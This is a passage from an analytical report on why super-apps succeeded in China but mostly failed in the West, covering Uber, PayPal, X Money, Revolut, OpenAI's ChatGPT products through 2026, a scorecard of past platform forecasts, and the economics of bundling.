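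Even customers who use both services mostly don't do so in one app. Uber still runs a separate Uber Eats app, and in 2025 the rides app was producing only about $10 billion a year in delivery bookings, or 12% of all delivery bookings. When an analyst asked that August whether Uber should have a single super-app, Khosrowshahi said the company had been debating it, and that giving food more space in the rides app could make booking a ride worse. The teams in charge of the two apps had also each wanted to improve only their own. Uber was moving slowly towards a super-app, but it wanted two well-tuned apps that promoted each other at the right moment.

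Uber One is probably the better evidence of consolidation. It bundles benefits on rides and deliveries for one fee, and members' share of delivery bookings rose by about 20 percentage points in two years. But Khosrowshahi acknowledged in 2025 that Uber One had been popular with delivery customers and harder to sell to riders.

So far, Uber has failed to keep its 2019 promise. To keep it, Uber would have to handle more than half of people's local travel and shopping, but most of its customers use it for only one kind of errand. It is a partial success by a much narrower measure, because it got about 40 million people a month to use two services that most firms sell separately. Uber could do better before the ten years end in 2029, but its rate of change so far makes full success very unlikely.

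### PayPal's super-app

Unlike Uber, PayPal had a payment account that people could use almost anywhere online. In February 2021 its chief executive, Dan Schulman, told investors that by 2025 PayPal would have $50 billion in annual revenue and 750 million active accounts, up from 377 million at the end of 2020. He planned to get there partly by turning the payment app into a super-app for money and shopping.

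PayPal released the new app that September. Besides sending money and paying in shops, customers could open a savings account provided by Synchrony Bank, receive their wages early, pay household bills and buy cryptocurrency. They could also find discounts through Honey, a shopping tool that PayPal had bought for about $4 billion. PayPal planned to add investments later. It kept Venmo, its popular American app for sending money to friends, separate.

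In February 2022, less than five months after the launch, PayPal abandoned its target of 750 million accounts. It had found 4.5 million accounts created illegitimately to collect its sign-up rewards, and it decided to spend less on attracting customers who rarely came back. Tencent had also paid people to start using WeChat Pay, but those users had friends to send money to and a reason to open WeChat every day. The average PayPal account made about 45 payments in 2021, fewer than one a week.

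PayPal had 438 million active accounts in the autumn of 2025 and revenue of roughly $33 billion a year, well short of both targets. It remained a large and profitable payments company, but the super-app failed. The targets assumed that the pandemic online shopping boom of 2020 would continue, which complicates the comparison a little. Slower online shopping can explain the disappointing revenue, but not why so few people used the app for the rest of their finances.

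### X as the "everything app"

Elon Musk's online bank X.com, founded in 1999, merged into the company that became PayPal. In October 2022, shortly before buying Twitter for $44 billion, Musk wrote that the purchase would speed up the creation of "X, the everything app". Unlike PayPal, Twitter already had an audience that checked the app every day.

Payments were central to the plan. Musk estimated that they could bring in $1.3 billion a year, and X had received licences to transfer money in several US states (Fortune, 2023). In October 2023 Musk told X's staff that the platform should handle people's entire financial lives, and he expected this to be in place by the end of 2024, but it was not. In February 2025 X planned to launch a digital wallet with transfers between users later that year, with Visa as the first partner (Fore, 2025, *Elon Musk's X Money partnership with Visa is a gamechanger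 for payments*). A year later the service, X Money, was only entering internal testing, although X had licences in more than 40 states and was aiming for one billion users (Poddar, 2026, *Elon Musk pushes X into finance*).

In March 2026 Musk promised early public access to X Money the following month, according to a Reuters report cited in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in April. The service was live by late June, when people could deposit money and send it to each other, functions that Adams (2026) called rudimentary in *Elon Musk's 'bank' is live. What it needs to threaten fintechs*. A limited US rollout began on 27 July, but only for people who paid for an X subscription (Washenko, 2026, *X Money begins limited US rollout*).

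Cross River Bank provides the banking for X Money, which carries X's brand, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk launches invite-only X Money with a Visa debit card* (2026). Members get a Visa debit card, 3% back on some purchases, and 6% interest if they deposit at least $1,000. They need a subscription that costs at least $8 a month, or $96 a year, so the first $1,600 of a deposit earns only enough interest each year to cover the fee. A high interest rate can attract savers, but it gives them no particular reason to use X for everyday payments.

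In September X began requiring the American creators it pays for their posts to receive the money through X Money. MediaPost's *X Money Takes Over Creator Payouts* (2026) described this as a way to bring in more users. Like WeChat's red packets, the rule gives people a balance to spend, but it reaches only the people X pays.

By late 2026, four years after Musk bought it, X had added calls, job listings, an AI chatbot and a basic money account to its social network. Musk and X had missed their 2024 and 2025 target dates, and ordinary users still could not join X Money freely. X has so far failed as an everything app. X Money is too new to judge its prospects from its present size, although analysts told Adams it would need to offer broader financial services to thrive in a crowded market.

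### Why rivals and habits matter

Competition from strong single-purpose rivals comes closest to explaining the difference between China and the West, because it fits all three companies and applies less to WeChat. Forrester argues that WeChat met few established competitors when it first moved beyond messaging, whereas Meta's payment service had to compete with Apple Pay, Google Pay, PayPal and Venmo. X Money now faces Venmo, Zelle and Cash App. PayPal faced many of the same services in 2021, and people who wanted to save or invest already had banks and brokers. Uber competes for food orders with DoorDash, which has agreed to buy the grocery-delivery company Instacart. According to Szumski, Instacart had also held talks with Uber.

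Rivals such as DoorDash have little reason to join a super-app. Dididache offered its taxis inside WeChat because it gained customers there. DoorDash would gain much less from a mini-program inside Uber, and would help a direct competitor learn about its customers. Uber's hotel and restaurant-booking partners, Expedia and OpenTable, are in businesses that Uber had not already entered. Even a willing partner may leave once it can attract customers alone. Uber offers Waymo's driverless cars in Austin and Atlanta, but Szumski noted that Waymo has increasingly entered new cities without Uber.

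How often people opened the app probably mattered too. People already opened WeChat many times a day for messages when it added payments. Uber's monthly consumers averaged about six trips a month in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.1 billion trips over the quarter, and PayPal's customers made less than one payment a week. X had daily users but no payments for most of its four years. None of the three started with both a daily habit and a working way to pay. But a daily habit is not enough on its own, since Facebook's Messenger bots had a huge daily audience and still failed.

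### Cards, phones and app-store rules

Western shoppers already had cards, which helps explain why X has to offer 6% interest and cash back to get people to try X Money. It explains much less about Uber and PayPal, which already had their customers' payment details. A lack of demand for a new way to pay can't have stopped PayPal's customers from using its savings account or Uber's riders from ordering groceries.

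Forrester also argues that Apple's and Google's phone software already does what a super-app does. An iPhone gathers apps on one screen, Apple reviews them, and the phone can save the owner's cards and passwords. But Chinese phones run the same two systems, and WeChat succeeded on both. Google's app store is not available in China, so Android developers there have to deal with several phone makers' stores, which a mini-program lets them avoid. This plausibly helps WeChat on Android, but it does not explain why Chinese iPhone owners also use mini-programs.

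There is better evidence that Western demand was weak. Apple's App Clips and Google's Instant Apps let people open a small part of an app without installing it. Forrester observed that brands had shown little interest in such features, and in 2025 Google announced that it would shut Instant Apps down. Apple and Google controlled the phones and the app stores, so no outsider's rules stood in their way, but they still could not make small apps popular. Most Western customers had presumably installed the apps they used often, and a new way to open a restaurant's menu saved them little effort.

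Companies that tried to build super-apps have most reason to blame Apple's rules for their failure. For years Apple restricted apps that contained other apps. In 2020 it repeatedly rejected Facebook's gaming app, which let people play small games without installing them. Facebook eventually released an iPhone version without the games, although Android users could play them. The rejections are direct evidence that Apple blocked part of a Western attempt at a super-app.

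The US Department of Justice sued Apple in March 2024, accusing it of illegally protecting the iPhone's position. It alleged that Apple had deliberately held back super-apps because people who did everything in one could switch more easily to another brand of phone. The complaint quoted an internal Apple document warning that if mini-programs became popular, "iOS stickiness goes down". Apple denies breaking the law, and in 2025 a judge let the case continue without deciding whether it had.

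Apple has since relaxed its position. Its guidelines now allow mini-programs written in the languages used for web pages, though the host app must give Apple a list of them and ask each user before sharing personal data with one. In November 2025 Apple launched the Mini Apps Partner Program for apps that host other companies' mini-programs. Apple normally takes up to 30% of purchases of digital goods, such as extra lives in a game. Under the programme it takes 15% if the host app uses certain Apple tools, including one that checks a customer's age range.

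Apple has never charged its commission on physical goods and services such as taxi rides, meals and hotel rooms. Uber could add hotels and groceries without giving Apple a share, but its customers still mostly used one service. PayPal's savings accounts and X's money transfers didn't need mini-programs either. Apple's rules probably did discourage mini-games and may have discouraged companies from planning a broader super-app, but they don't explain the weak results of Uber, PayPal and X in the services Apple allowed. If the rules were the main obstacle, Western mini-programs should start to spread now that Apple has loosened them.

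### Trust and regulation

Forrester's evidence on trust is a 2022 survey in which 58% of online adults in China's big cities trusted what brands posted on social media, compared with 20% of online adults in the United States. Trusting a brand's posts is different from trusting an app with money, and the Chinese sample left out rural areas. PayPal's super-app failed even though hundreds of millions of people already trusted the company with their money.

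Distrust is a more plausible problem for X in particular. Fortune reported in 2023 that controversial posts and Musk's own remarks had put off advertisers. The letter published by the Senate Banking Committee raised concerns about investigations and X's reported dealings with sanctioned people or organisations. But X Money was closed to most people until recently, so nobody can yet measure how many would refuse to join.

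Regulation delayed X. In the United States, companies that transfer money usually need a licence from each state, and X went from several licences in late 2023 to more than 40 in early 2026. It is hard to blame the regulators for all of this delay, because Musk presumably knew about state licences when he promised a full service by the end of 2024. Regulation does not explain the results at PayPal, which already had its licences, or at Uber, which did not need any to sell hotel rooms.

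Forrester also expects competition rules to make it harder for American technology giants to build a super-app, but no competition authority stopped Uber, PayPal or X. Uber agreed in 2026 to buy Delivery Hero, though the deal has yet to close. Stricter competition law is only a plausible reason why companies such as Google or Meta have not tried harder.

### Revolut and the case for adding services

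Some Western firms have done very well by adding services, which is the best argument against the claim that Western customers simply prefer separate apps. Revolut, a financial company based in London, started in 2015 with a card for spending abroad at good exchange rates. It later added savings, loans, share and cryptocurrency trading, insurance, hotel bookings and mobile data for travellers, and it calls itself a financial super-app. It made a pre-tax profit of about £1.1 billion in 2024, and its customer base grew from 52.5 million at the end of that year to more than 65 million in November 2025.

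Revolut succeeded at the kind of expansion PayPal attempted, with many of the same products. One likely difference is the order in which the products came. Travellers already used Revolut's card for everyday purchases, and someone who checks their balance after each purchase will see an offer of a savings account. Most PayPal customers encountered the company only at online checkouts. Revolut also began as a cheap alternative to banks that charged heavily for foreign spending, so it had a clear advantage before it offered anything else.

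Revolut still mainly combines financial services, with a few travel services attached. It chooses its partners, much as Uber does, and outside companies can't submit mini-programs for its customers to open. Its customers held about £30 billion with it at the end of 2024, or roughly £575 each. Balances vary widely, but an average that low suggests that many customers kept their main bank account elsewhere, and that Revolut had not taken over most of its customers' banking, let alone the rest of what they did on their phones.

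## ChatGPT as a super-app, 2023 to 2026

Revolut mostly added its own services to a card that people already used. OpenAI has tried that with ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022, and has also tried WeChat's method of letting other companies offer services inside the app. From 2023 to 2025 it gave outside companies three different ways to do this. In 2026 it turned to merging its own products, then opened the merged product to outside developers.

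### Plugins and the GPT Store

OpenAI announced plugins in March 2023 with a dozen partners, including Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable and Slack. In its demonstration, someone asked ChatGPT for a restaurant for Saturday and a vegan recipe for Sunday. ChatGPT found the restaurant through OpenTable, calculated the recipe's calories with Wolfram, and put the ingredients in an Instacart basket.

To offer a plugin, a company published a short description of its service and a list of the requests its computers would accept. ChatGPT used both to determine when to send a request and what to put in it, so the company, unlike Alexa's developers, did not have to anticipate every phrase a user might choose. But only paying subscribers had access, and they could turn on only three plugins at a time. They had to pick these from a list before starting a conversation, so they still had to know what was available.

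OpenAI shut plugins down in April 2024. Sam Altman, its chief executive, seems to have had doubts by May 2023. A developer who attended a private meeting with him that month published notes of it, then removed them at OpenAI's request. According to the notes, Altman said most plugins had not found a real market, because companies that thought they wanted to be inside ChatGPT actually wanted ChatGPT inside their own apps.

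The replacement was GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that subscribers could make by writing instructions and uploading files. When OpenAI opened a store for them in January 2024, users had already made more than three million. WeChat had about 3.5 million mini-programs at the time, but the two numbers are hardly comparable. A restaurant's mini-program takes orders and payments, while a typical GPT was a set of instructions for one kind of conversation, such as planning a hike, and had no way to charge anyone. OpenAI promised to pay American builders based on how much people used their GPTs, and by March 2024 it was testing this with a small group.

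In April 2026 OpenAI released workspace agents, which a team builds once and uses together for jobs such as preparing reports. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) called them "an evolution of GPTs". Colleagues share them within one organisation rather than through a public store.

### Apps, shopping and a browser

OpenAI's third attempt was Apps in ChatGPT, presented at its developer conference in October 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users (OpenAI, 2025). An app could show its own buttons, maps or pictures in the conversation. Users could start an app by naming it, and ChatGPT could suggest one when it seemed relevant, which made apps easier to find than plugins. Constellation Research's *OpenAI sets SDKs for app integrations, agentic AI building blocks* described demonstrations with the design companies Canva and Figma and the course provider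 Coursera. The research firm Sacra lists Instacart, one of the original plugin partners, among the connected apps. The apps lasted longer than the plugins, but by July 2026 OpenAI was again using the name "plugins" for its connections to outside software.

Shopping went worse. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from some online shops without leaving the chat. ChatGPT passed on the order and payment details, and the seller charged the card, shipped the goods and paid OpenAI a fee. In March 2026 OpenAI let merchants use their own checkouts instead and focused ChatGPT on helping people find products. Walmart had found that shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to its own website. A shortage of customers can't explain this result, and neither can the lack of a screen, since ChatGPT could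 show pictures and prices, unlike most Alexa speakers.

A browser seemed to avoid the need for partners, because it can open any website. OpenAI released its browser, Atlas, for Mac in October 2025. It put ChatGPT in a panel beside the page and had an agent mode that clicked and typed for the user. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reported that these automated tasks had tended to stop after a few minutes.

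OpenAI's earlier agents had similar trouble. Neither Operator nor its successor, ChatGPT Agent, gained many users, according to *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet*, a profile of Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's core products. Sottiaux said they came too early, when the models were so unreliable that OpenAI had to heavily restrict what the agents could do. The profile adds that consumers didn't really know what to do with them, much as smart speaker owners had struggled to find new skills.

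OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about 30 days' notice that the Atlas browser would stop working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its release. It suggested they export their bookmarks to another browser, such as Chrome. OpenAI moved the browsing features into ChatGPT's desktop app and an extension for Google's Chrome, so it kept the technology but gave up trying to own the browser.

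### The memo of March 2026

By early 2026 OpenAI had separate desktop apps for ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex, its agent for writing software. In March the Wall Street Journal reported on a memo in which Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the company would merge the three. She said OpenAI had spread its efforts across too many apps, which was slowing the company down and making it harder to reach the quality it wanted.

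MacRumors' *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser* summarised the rest of the Journal's report, which said that some of the separate products had not appealed to customers and that OpenAI wanted to recover ground from Anthropic, which was winning over programmers and businesses with its rival assistant, Claude. Simo had told a staff meeting that the company had to avoid "side quests". A spokeswoman said that a single app would help OpenAI's teams work together and let its researchers concentrate on improving one product.

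These are sensible reasons to reorganise, but they mostly concern OpenAI's staff. Three apps need three sets of engineers, and an improvement to one may never reach the others. Customers may well get a better product from the change, but the memo is not evidence that they had wanted to do everything in one place. The plan also left the phone app, which most resembles a super-app like WeChat, unchanged.

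OpenAI also needed revenue. Most people used ChatGPT for free, and executives saw it as a way to lead them to more valuable products, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Declares Chat Dead in Shift to Super App* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. A senior employee told the newspaper that "chat is dead". The merger was taking place as OpenAI raced to go public (Nolan, *OpenAI is betting on a super app*, 2026).

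### A month-end report in ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released the merged desktop app on 9 July 2026, together with ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks built on the technology behind Codex. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, called it the company's "long-awaited super app". OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) recommends starting with a familiar task and suggests a month-end budget variance, which compares what a department spent with what it had planned to spend. From the functions OpenAI describes, the task would go roughly like this:

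1. The employee connects the programs that hold the figures, such as Google Drive, SharePoint or Slack, by choosing plugins from a directory.
2. The employee asks for a comparison of last month's spending with the budget and a set of slides in the department's usual template. Typing "@" and a program's name directs ChatGPT to a particular source. Otherwise it chooses one from the request.
3. ChatGPT divides the job into smaller steps. It finds the figures, copies them into Excel or Google Sheets, and reconciles them, which means checking that the different records agree.
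4. If no plugin covers a source, ChatGPT can open a website in its built-in browser. On a desktop computer it can also click and type in the employee's own programs.
5. It drafts the slides and checks the results. The employee can watch, answer questions or change the instructions while it works.
6. ChatGPT asks for approval before important actions, depending on the settings. The employee can then schedule the job to run every month, or whenever new figures arrive by e-mail.

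OpenAI reported that ChatGPT Work had cut month-end work for OpenAI's finance team from days to hours. The company sells the product, and it gave no figures for mistakes or for the time people spent checking the work. Still, month-end work is a much longer task than anything Alexa or the Messenger bots attempted, and the agent can keep working for hours without the user.

ChatGPT Work avoids much of the work of connecting programs that held back company portals, because it can use ready-made plugins or operate a program's ordinary screens. The company still needs the other programs, although the employee opens them less often. In this example, the budget stays in SharePoint, the discussion stays in Slack and the comparison ends up in Excel.

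At first the merger was rather shallow. OpenAI's release notes describe a switch between ChatGPT and Codex, and a further choice between Chat and Work inside ChatGPT. Codex remained a separate view with its own history. This was tidier than three separate apps, but users still had to decide which one to use for each task.

### What the September conference added

OpenAI announced more than 20 products and features at its developer conference, DevDay, on 29 September 2026. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, concluded that the company wanted ChatGPT to become an "operating system for work". Uber had used a similar phrase about everyday life in 2019.

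The most ambitious product was dots, agents that keep running and remember earlier work. Each has its own computer in a data centre, so it can continue when the user's laptop is closed. Shipper's dot sorted incoming e-mails and Slack messages, and while Shipper was rescheduling a flight, it warned that the new time clashed with an unread meeting request. But it also dropped messages and often failed to connect to the browser, and Shipper thought it too buggy to recommend that week. MacRumors reported that OpenAI extended dots to more subscribers and regions on 2 December, which suggests that the company had become more confident in the product.

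OpenAI also added Space, a shared area for files, with its own programs for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Shipper saw these as replacements for Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. An agent is slow at editing a Google document through a browser because Google designed the program for people, whereas a dot can edit OpenAI's own documents without that delay. The difference gives OpenAI a reason to move files out of other companies' programs, which would be much closer to consolidation than reading from them. Offering its own programs also makes OpenAI a competitor of companies whose software ChatGPT needs to use.

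For outside companies, OpenAI offered several routes to its customers. 赛博禅心 (2026), in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, a Chinese account of the conference, lists them:

- Developers can turn a plugin into a complete app that runs inside ChatGPT.
- Customers can sign in to 16 partners' products with a ChatGPT account and use their ChatGPT allowance there.
- Large companies can spend money they have already committed to OpenAI on software from 32 partners, through a marketplace.
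- Colleagues can call on ChatGPT from inside Slack and Microsoft Teams.

The full apps are the closest OpenAI has come to mini-programs. The marketplace gives OpenAI part of the advantage Microsoft has with Teams, because a business can buy a new program without finding a new budget. But signing in to other services with ChatGPT and using it from Slack both bring ChatGPT to the places where people already work. They fit Altman's reported 2023 remark about what companies really wanted, and they could make ChatGPT more widely used without making it the only place to do anything.

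OpenAI told developers in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) that they could now reach 1.2 billion weekly users through ChatGPT, not far below WeChat's 1.45 billion monthly users. In late July, The Information had reported that ChatGPT was only nearing one billion, seven months after OpenAI's target date for reaching that number.

### How much people use it, and for what

Most of those 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT to chat. Far fewer use its agents, though that number grew very quickly during 2026. The February figure below for agents comes from 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, the July figures from 鲍's *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, and the September figures from IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The February figure for ChatGPT users comes from CTV News.

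| 2026 | ChatGPT users | Users of Codex and ChatGPT Work | Agent users as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 900 million | Under 1 million (Codex only) | About 0.1% |
| 21 July | Over 900 million | 10 million | About 1% |
| 29 September | Over 1.2 billion | Over 35 million | About 3% |

Agent use more than tripled in ten weeks, faster than Teams grew in its first years. But the total includes programmers who use Codex only to write software. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that about 20% of Codex users did other kinds of office work, and that this group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers. Its share has presumably grown since, but OpenAI's combined figure does not separate the two groups.

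Some large employers have adopted ChatGPT. In October, Uber began giving ChatGPT Work to more than 30,000 staff after a pilot with 1,000 (Constantin, 2026, *Uber gives more than 30,000 staff OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent*). Access is a poor measure of use, as the early seat counts for Lotus Notes showed, so it will be more useful to know how many of those employees still give it tasks a year later.

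OpenAI's own data on what people ask for are better than anything available for earlier super-apps. In October it published a classification of one million ChatGPT requests from each month between July 2024 and September 2026. A language model sorted the requests, which all came from adults with consumer accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 files:

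| Share of consumer requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

OpenAI is building an app for work, yet the share of ChatGPT requests related to work has fallen. Their number has still nearly quadrupled since the summer of 2024 if each person sends about as many requests as before, because ChatGPT had roughly 200 million weekly users then, a sixth of the number it has now. The data also leave out business accounts and Codex, where much of the professional use has probably gone. Among ordinary subscribers, the figures show growing use of ChatGPT for advice, pictures and conversation. ChatGPT can help them write an e-mail or fix a tap without using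 another company's service.

ChatGPT has taken its most visible share of an existing activity in search. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said in an interview on 2 November that it handled about 20% as many search-like queries as Google, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). The count covers questions that people would once have typed into a search engine and that cause ChatGPT to search the web. If the two companies' counts are comparable, ChatGPT has about a sixth of their combined total.

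In the same interview, Fry put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion, the same figure OpenAI had announced five weeks earlier. Both numbers are rounded, so growth may have continued, but not by enough to raise the figure.

OpenAI is now merging Chat and Work themselves, so users will no longer have to decide in advance whether a request is a question or a task. *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the merger began in late November with a small group of subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, and that OpenAI plans a wider release in December. Anthropic had already put its own chat and office agent in one interface in September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式 两者共享使用额度* (2026).

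The two will also share one usage allowance, and some paying subscribers have complained that they will run out sooner. OpenAI expects this to affect only its heaviest users, and conversations with its fastest model will remain unlimited. Tencent pays very little when someone opens another WeChat mini-program, so it can encourage people to use as many as they like, but a long agent task uses a lot of computing power, which OpenAI has to ration or charge for. Its new $500 plan offers 25 times the usage of the cheaper Plus subscription. People may keep doing simple tasks in other programs if every task in ChatGPT counts against their allowance.

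### Its own products and other people's

OpenAI has merged its products quickly because it owned them all. It could close Atlas with a month's notice and move Codex into another app without asking anyone. Uber could likewise have put Uber Eats in its rides app at any time. To follow WeChat's model, OpenAI also needs other companies to build for ChatGPT, which it can't order them to do.

ChatGPT now meets Gartner's definition of a super-app, which Uber, PayPal and X never did. But OpenAI has let outside companies build inside ChatGPT since 2023, and it replaced two of its earlier formats within about a year or two. A company that built a plugin in 2023 had to build again for Apps in ChatGPT. Some will hesitate to build a third time, especially if they sell document or team software that OpenAI now offers too.

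According to the profile of Sottiaux, OpenAI can't copy WeChat directly, because Americans already have Gmail, credit cards and Venmo, and ChatGPT has to connect to these. OpenAI's agents can often operate a website whose owner has built nothing for ChatGPT, an advantage Uber's app lacked. That helps users get things done, but it gives OpenAI no control over the account, the payment or the rules, all of which Tencent controls on WeChat.

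### The score

Sottiaux told the Financial Times that OpenAI was building towards a personal agent that could help people "across everything in your life". ChatGPT does not yet do anywhere near half of that. Plugins, Instant Checkout and Atlas are better treated as early versions of one case than as separate platforms, each of which would fail the ten-year test. Counting them separately would give one company's experiments more weight in the reference class than WeChat. The merged product is only five months old and its use is growing fast, so the case is pending. It could not count as a full success before July 2036.

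Several numbers would settle the question sooner, most directly the share of office tasks that people at companies with ChatGPT Work start there, measured from their computers instead of from OpenAI's accounts. If that share passed half and the same people spent much less time in Word, Slack and e-mail, work would be consolidating in ChatGPT. For consumers, the most useful figure is the share of a partner's orders or bookings that comes through ChatGPT. Uber's rides app produced about 12% of the company's delivery bookings in 2025, even though Uber owned both services. If Instacart or Expedia reported a share well above that, ChatGPT would have done better than Uber at sending its users to a second service.

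The number of people using agents will soon be a less useful measure. Once Chat and Work are one product, OpenAI could count everyone who asks it a question as a user of the merged app, much as Microsoft counted people who joined a Teams meeting. Counting completed multi-step tasks, with and without other companies' software, would avoid that problem.

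## What the cases share and where they differ

OpenAI's merged app is too new to score, but most of the earlier cases are old enough. The table below applies the ten-year test to all of them. The last three rows cover Microsoft Office, smartphone operating systems, and enterprise resource planning (ERP), which people rarely mention alongside super-apps. ERP is software that large companies use to run their accounts, stock and personnel from one set of records.

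| Case | Forecast or promise | Deadline | Result | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat | No dated forecast | None | Provisional success | Daily messaging, with payment added |
| Lotus Notes | 40 million users | 2000 | Temporary, partial success | Microsoft sold e-mail alongside Windows and Office |
| Consumer portals | The starting point for everything online | None | Failure | People went straight to sites they knew |
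| Company portals | $14.8 billion in sales | 2002 | Failure | Cost of each connection, then absorption into suites |
| Google Wave | One system for e-mail, chat and documents | None | Failure | E-mail reached everyone and Wave did not |
| Slack | One place to work and reach other software | None | Failure, though a large business | Microsoft included Teams with Office |
| Workplace | An alternative to all-staff e-mail and the intranet | None | Failure | Meta had no office software to sell with it |
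| Microsoft Teams | A "hub for teamwork" | None | Provisional success in chat and meetings | Customers already had it with Office |
| Voice assistants | 20%, then 40%, of phone interactions | 2019 and 2020 | Failure, at about 1% | Tapping was good enough |
| Messenger bots and Facebook M | Services inside a chat | None | Failure | Software misunderstood requests, and human staff cost too much |
| Super-apps worldwide | Half the world using several a day | 2027 | Almost certain failure | Hardly any exist in the West |
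| Uber | The "go-to app" for city life | None | Failure so far | Strong rivals in each service |
| PayPal | 750 million accounts | 2025 | Failure | Customers had banks and rarely opened the app |
| X | People's entire financial lives | End of 2024 | Failure so far | Late entry against established payment apps |
| Revolut | A financial super-app | None | Short of half, still growing | Many customers probably kept another bank |
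| ChatGPT | An agent for everything in a person's life | None | Pending until 2036 | Too early to say |
| Microsoft Office | Integrated software as the office standard | 1990 | Success, some years late | A low price for the set, during the move to Windows |
| Smartphone systems | A pocket computer with money, camera and maps | None | Success for Android | Control of the device |
| ERP | $52 billion in sales | 2002 | Partial success, with no supplier above half | Shared records, but costly customisation |

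Eight of these forecasts had a deadline, and none clearly came true on time. Notes passed 40 million users, but perhaps not by 2000. No comparable forecast preceded WeChat or Teams, which both provisionally count as successes.

### The causes compared

The most common cause of failure was that people already had something good enough. Someone with e-mail had little reason to move to Google Wave, and an iPhone owner could open a taxi app faster than explain the trip to Siri. But some of the successes replaced products that people liked. Microsoft Office displaced WordPerfect and Lotus 1-2-3, the leading word processor and spreadsheet of the early 1990s, even though both had passionate users, according to Hardcore Software's *Winning With the Suite*.

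Office had an advantage because its customers were changing computers anyway. *Ain't it "suite"?* (Gandal, Markovich and Riordan, 2018) describes how offices moved from DOS, Microsoft's text-based system, to Windows. Rivals struggled to write stable programs for Windows, while reviewers generally rated Microsoft's higher. WeChat likewise arrived when many people were getting their first smartphone and had no settled habits on it. A new device is not enough by itself, though, since the Echo was also new and people mostly used it for music and timers.

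Multi-homing is less useful for telling successes from failures because it appears in both. Many people in China have both WeChat and Alipay, and nearly half of the Microsoft 365 customers in Okta's data also have Google Workspace. Multi-homing limits how much a successful platform controls, but it didn't stop WeChat or Teams from growing.

Recruiting partners was a smaller obstacle than it seems. OpenTable has offered its reservations through Alexa, ChatGPT's plugins, OpenAI's Operator and Uber. A booking service gains from appearing in as many places as possible, so its presence gave none of these hosts an advantage over the others. The host's competitors, such as DoorDash in Uber's case, had good reason to stay away, and they were the partners a host most needed if it wanted to cover a whole activity.

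The cost of connecting services mattered most when the wrong party had to pay it. Employers paid for the panels in company portals, while outside companies paid for WeChat's mini-programs and gained customers through them. Developers also paid for their own Alexa skills, but many speaker owners never found them. ERP suppliers avoided much of this cost by writing the accounting, stock and personnel programs themselves to use the same records.

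Absorption into a suite differs from the other causes because the functions did come together, but under another company. Microsoft took corporate e-mail from Notes, became one of three companies that dominated the portal market, and overtook Slack, each time selling to customers who already bought Windows or Office. The buyers of groupware, portals and workplace chat got much of what the forecasters had described, but the companies that first promised it lost their lead.

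### What the successes had

Each success had an advantage that rivals could not easily copy. Tencent controlled payment inside WeChat, Apple and Google controlled the phone, and Microsoft's customers had already paid for Office when Teams arrived.

Several of the failures also had one of these advantages. PayPal controlled payment, Amazon controlled the Echo, and Microsoft's company social network, Yammer, came with Office. But people had no strong reason to open PayPal or Yammer every day, and no reason to do more than play music on the Echo. Messenger's bots had a huge daily audience but no means of payment at launch.

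Siri doesn't fit this pattern well. Apple controlled the iPhone, which people used all day, yet they still preferred tapping to talking to Siri. This kind of advantage puts a product in front of people, but they must also find it better than what they were doing before. Even with that condition added, the explanation was constructed after the outcomes were known. There are so few successes that other explanations would fit them about as well, including that WeChat and Office were simply better products than their rivals.

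### Why bundles sell

Economists have a more general account of why a bundle can win. Varian (2018), then Google's chief economist, gives an example with two customers and two programs. Each customer will pay up to these amounts:

| | Word processor | Spreadsheet | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | $120 | $100 | $220 |
| Noah | $100 | $120 | $220 |

If the seller prices each program separately, the best price is $100. Both customers buy both programs, and the seller earns $400. If the seller offers only the pair, it can charge $220 and earn $440, even though neither customer values the programs more than before. The customers value each program differently but put the same value on the pair, so a single price can capture all that both are willing to pay.

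The effect grows with the number of products. *Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) studied bundles of hundreds or thousands of digital goods. Suppose the amounts people would pay for a program are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The best single price is $50, at which half of them buy and the seller earns an average of $25 per person. Now suppose the seller bundles a very large number of such programs, and how much a person values one is unrelated to how much they value another. Each person values some programs highly and others little, but almost everyone's average is close to $50, so the seller can earn nearly $50 per program from each person.

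This works only when an extra copy costs the seller very little. In the same example, two programs sell better separately once each copy costs about $14 to supply. For a very large bundle, the limit is about $41. But if 99 people in 100 have no use for any given program, a cost of 41 cents a copy is enough to make the bundle the worse choice. Bakos and Brynjolfsson warn that the gain can also disappear if the bundle contains things some customers dislike, or if each item takes time to find and learn.

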